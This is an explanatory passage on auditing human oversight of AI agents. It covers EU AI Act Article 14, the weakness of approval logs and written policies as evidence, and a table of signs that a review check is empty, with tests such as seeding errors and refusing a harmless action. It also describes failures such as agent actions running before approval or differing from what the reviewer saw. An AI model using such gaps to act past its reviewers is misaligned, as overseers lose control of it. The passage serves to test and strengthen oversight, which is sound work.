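These percentages are approximate. A second person coded ten of the systems and agreed with the first coder on 90 percent of the judgements about released materials, but only 60 percent of those about how results were selected. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which may explain much of the disagreement. The researchers also recorded whether code was available but did not test whether it ran.

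### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) summarises the Act as saying that these systems should be designed to allow effective human oversight, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent that screens job applicants may well count as high-risk, while one that restarts web servers often will not. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an organisation has to check the current text for the date that applies to its kind of system.

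An approval log would be weak evidence that oversight is effective. It records that someone accepted a recommendation, but not whether they had the information, time and authority to refuse it. An auditor also couldn't use the log to tell a considered approval from one that the EDPS would treat as in effect automated. An organisation would have a stronger case if it could also show what reviewers saw, what happened when they refused, and how many deliberately planted errors they caught.

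A written policy requiring human oversight is weak evidence that the oversight works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required.

### Signs that a check exists only on paper

Most signs of an empty check also have an innocent explanation, so a team should test before drawing a conclusion.

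| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | The agent is almost always right | Plant seeded errors |
| Approvals take less time than reading the request | The reviewer already knew the case | Compare catch rates for fast and slow approvals |
| Nobody can name an error that the check stopped | There were no serious errors | Recheck a sample of approvals |
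| Reviewers' reasons repeat the agent's | The agent's reasons were good | Have some reviewers decide before they see the agent's reasons |
| Refused actions happen anyway | Someone with authority overruled the reviewer | Refuse a harmless action and see whether it runs |

The test in the last row is quick, and a team should run it first, because careful review doesn't help if the action goes ahead whatever the reviewer decides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends following a proposed action from approval to the lasting change it makes. This lets the team confirm that nothing changes before the approval and that the version that runs is the one the reviewer saw. The author's own approval queue failed this test.

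A request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action is another clear sign that a check does not work. Zhu and Cai call this notification rather than control. Comparing the times of the approval and the action is enough to expose it, so testers don't need to seed an error.

If a check fails these tests and the team can't repair it, removing it may be safer than keeping it. A failed check wastes the reviewers' time, and other people may be less careful because they think someone has already reviewed the recommendation.
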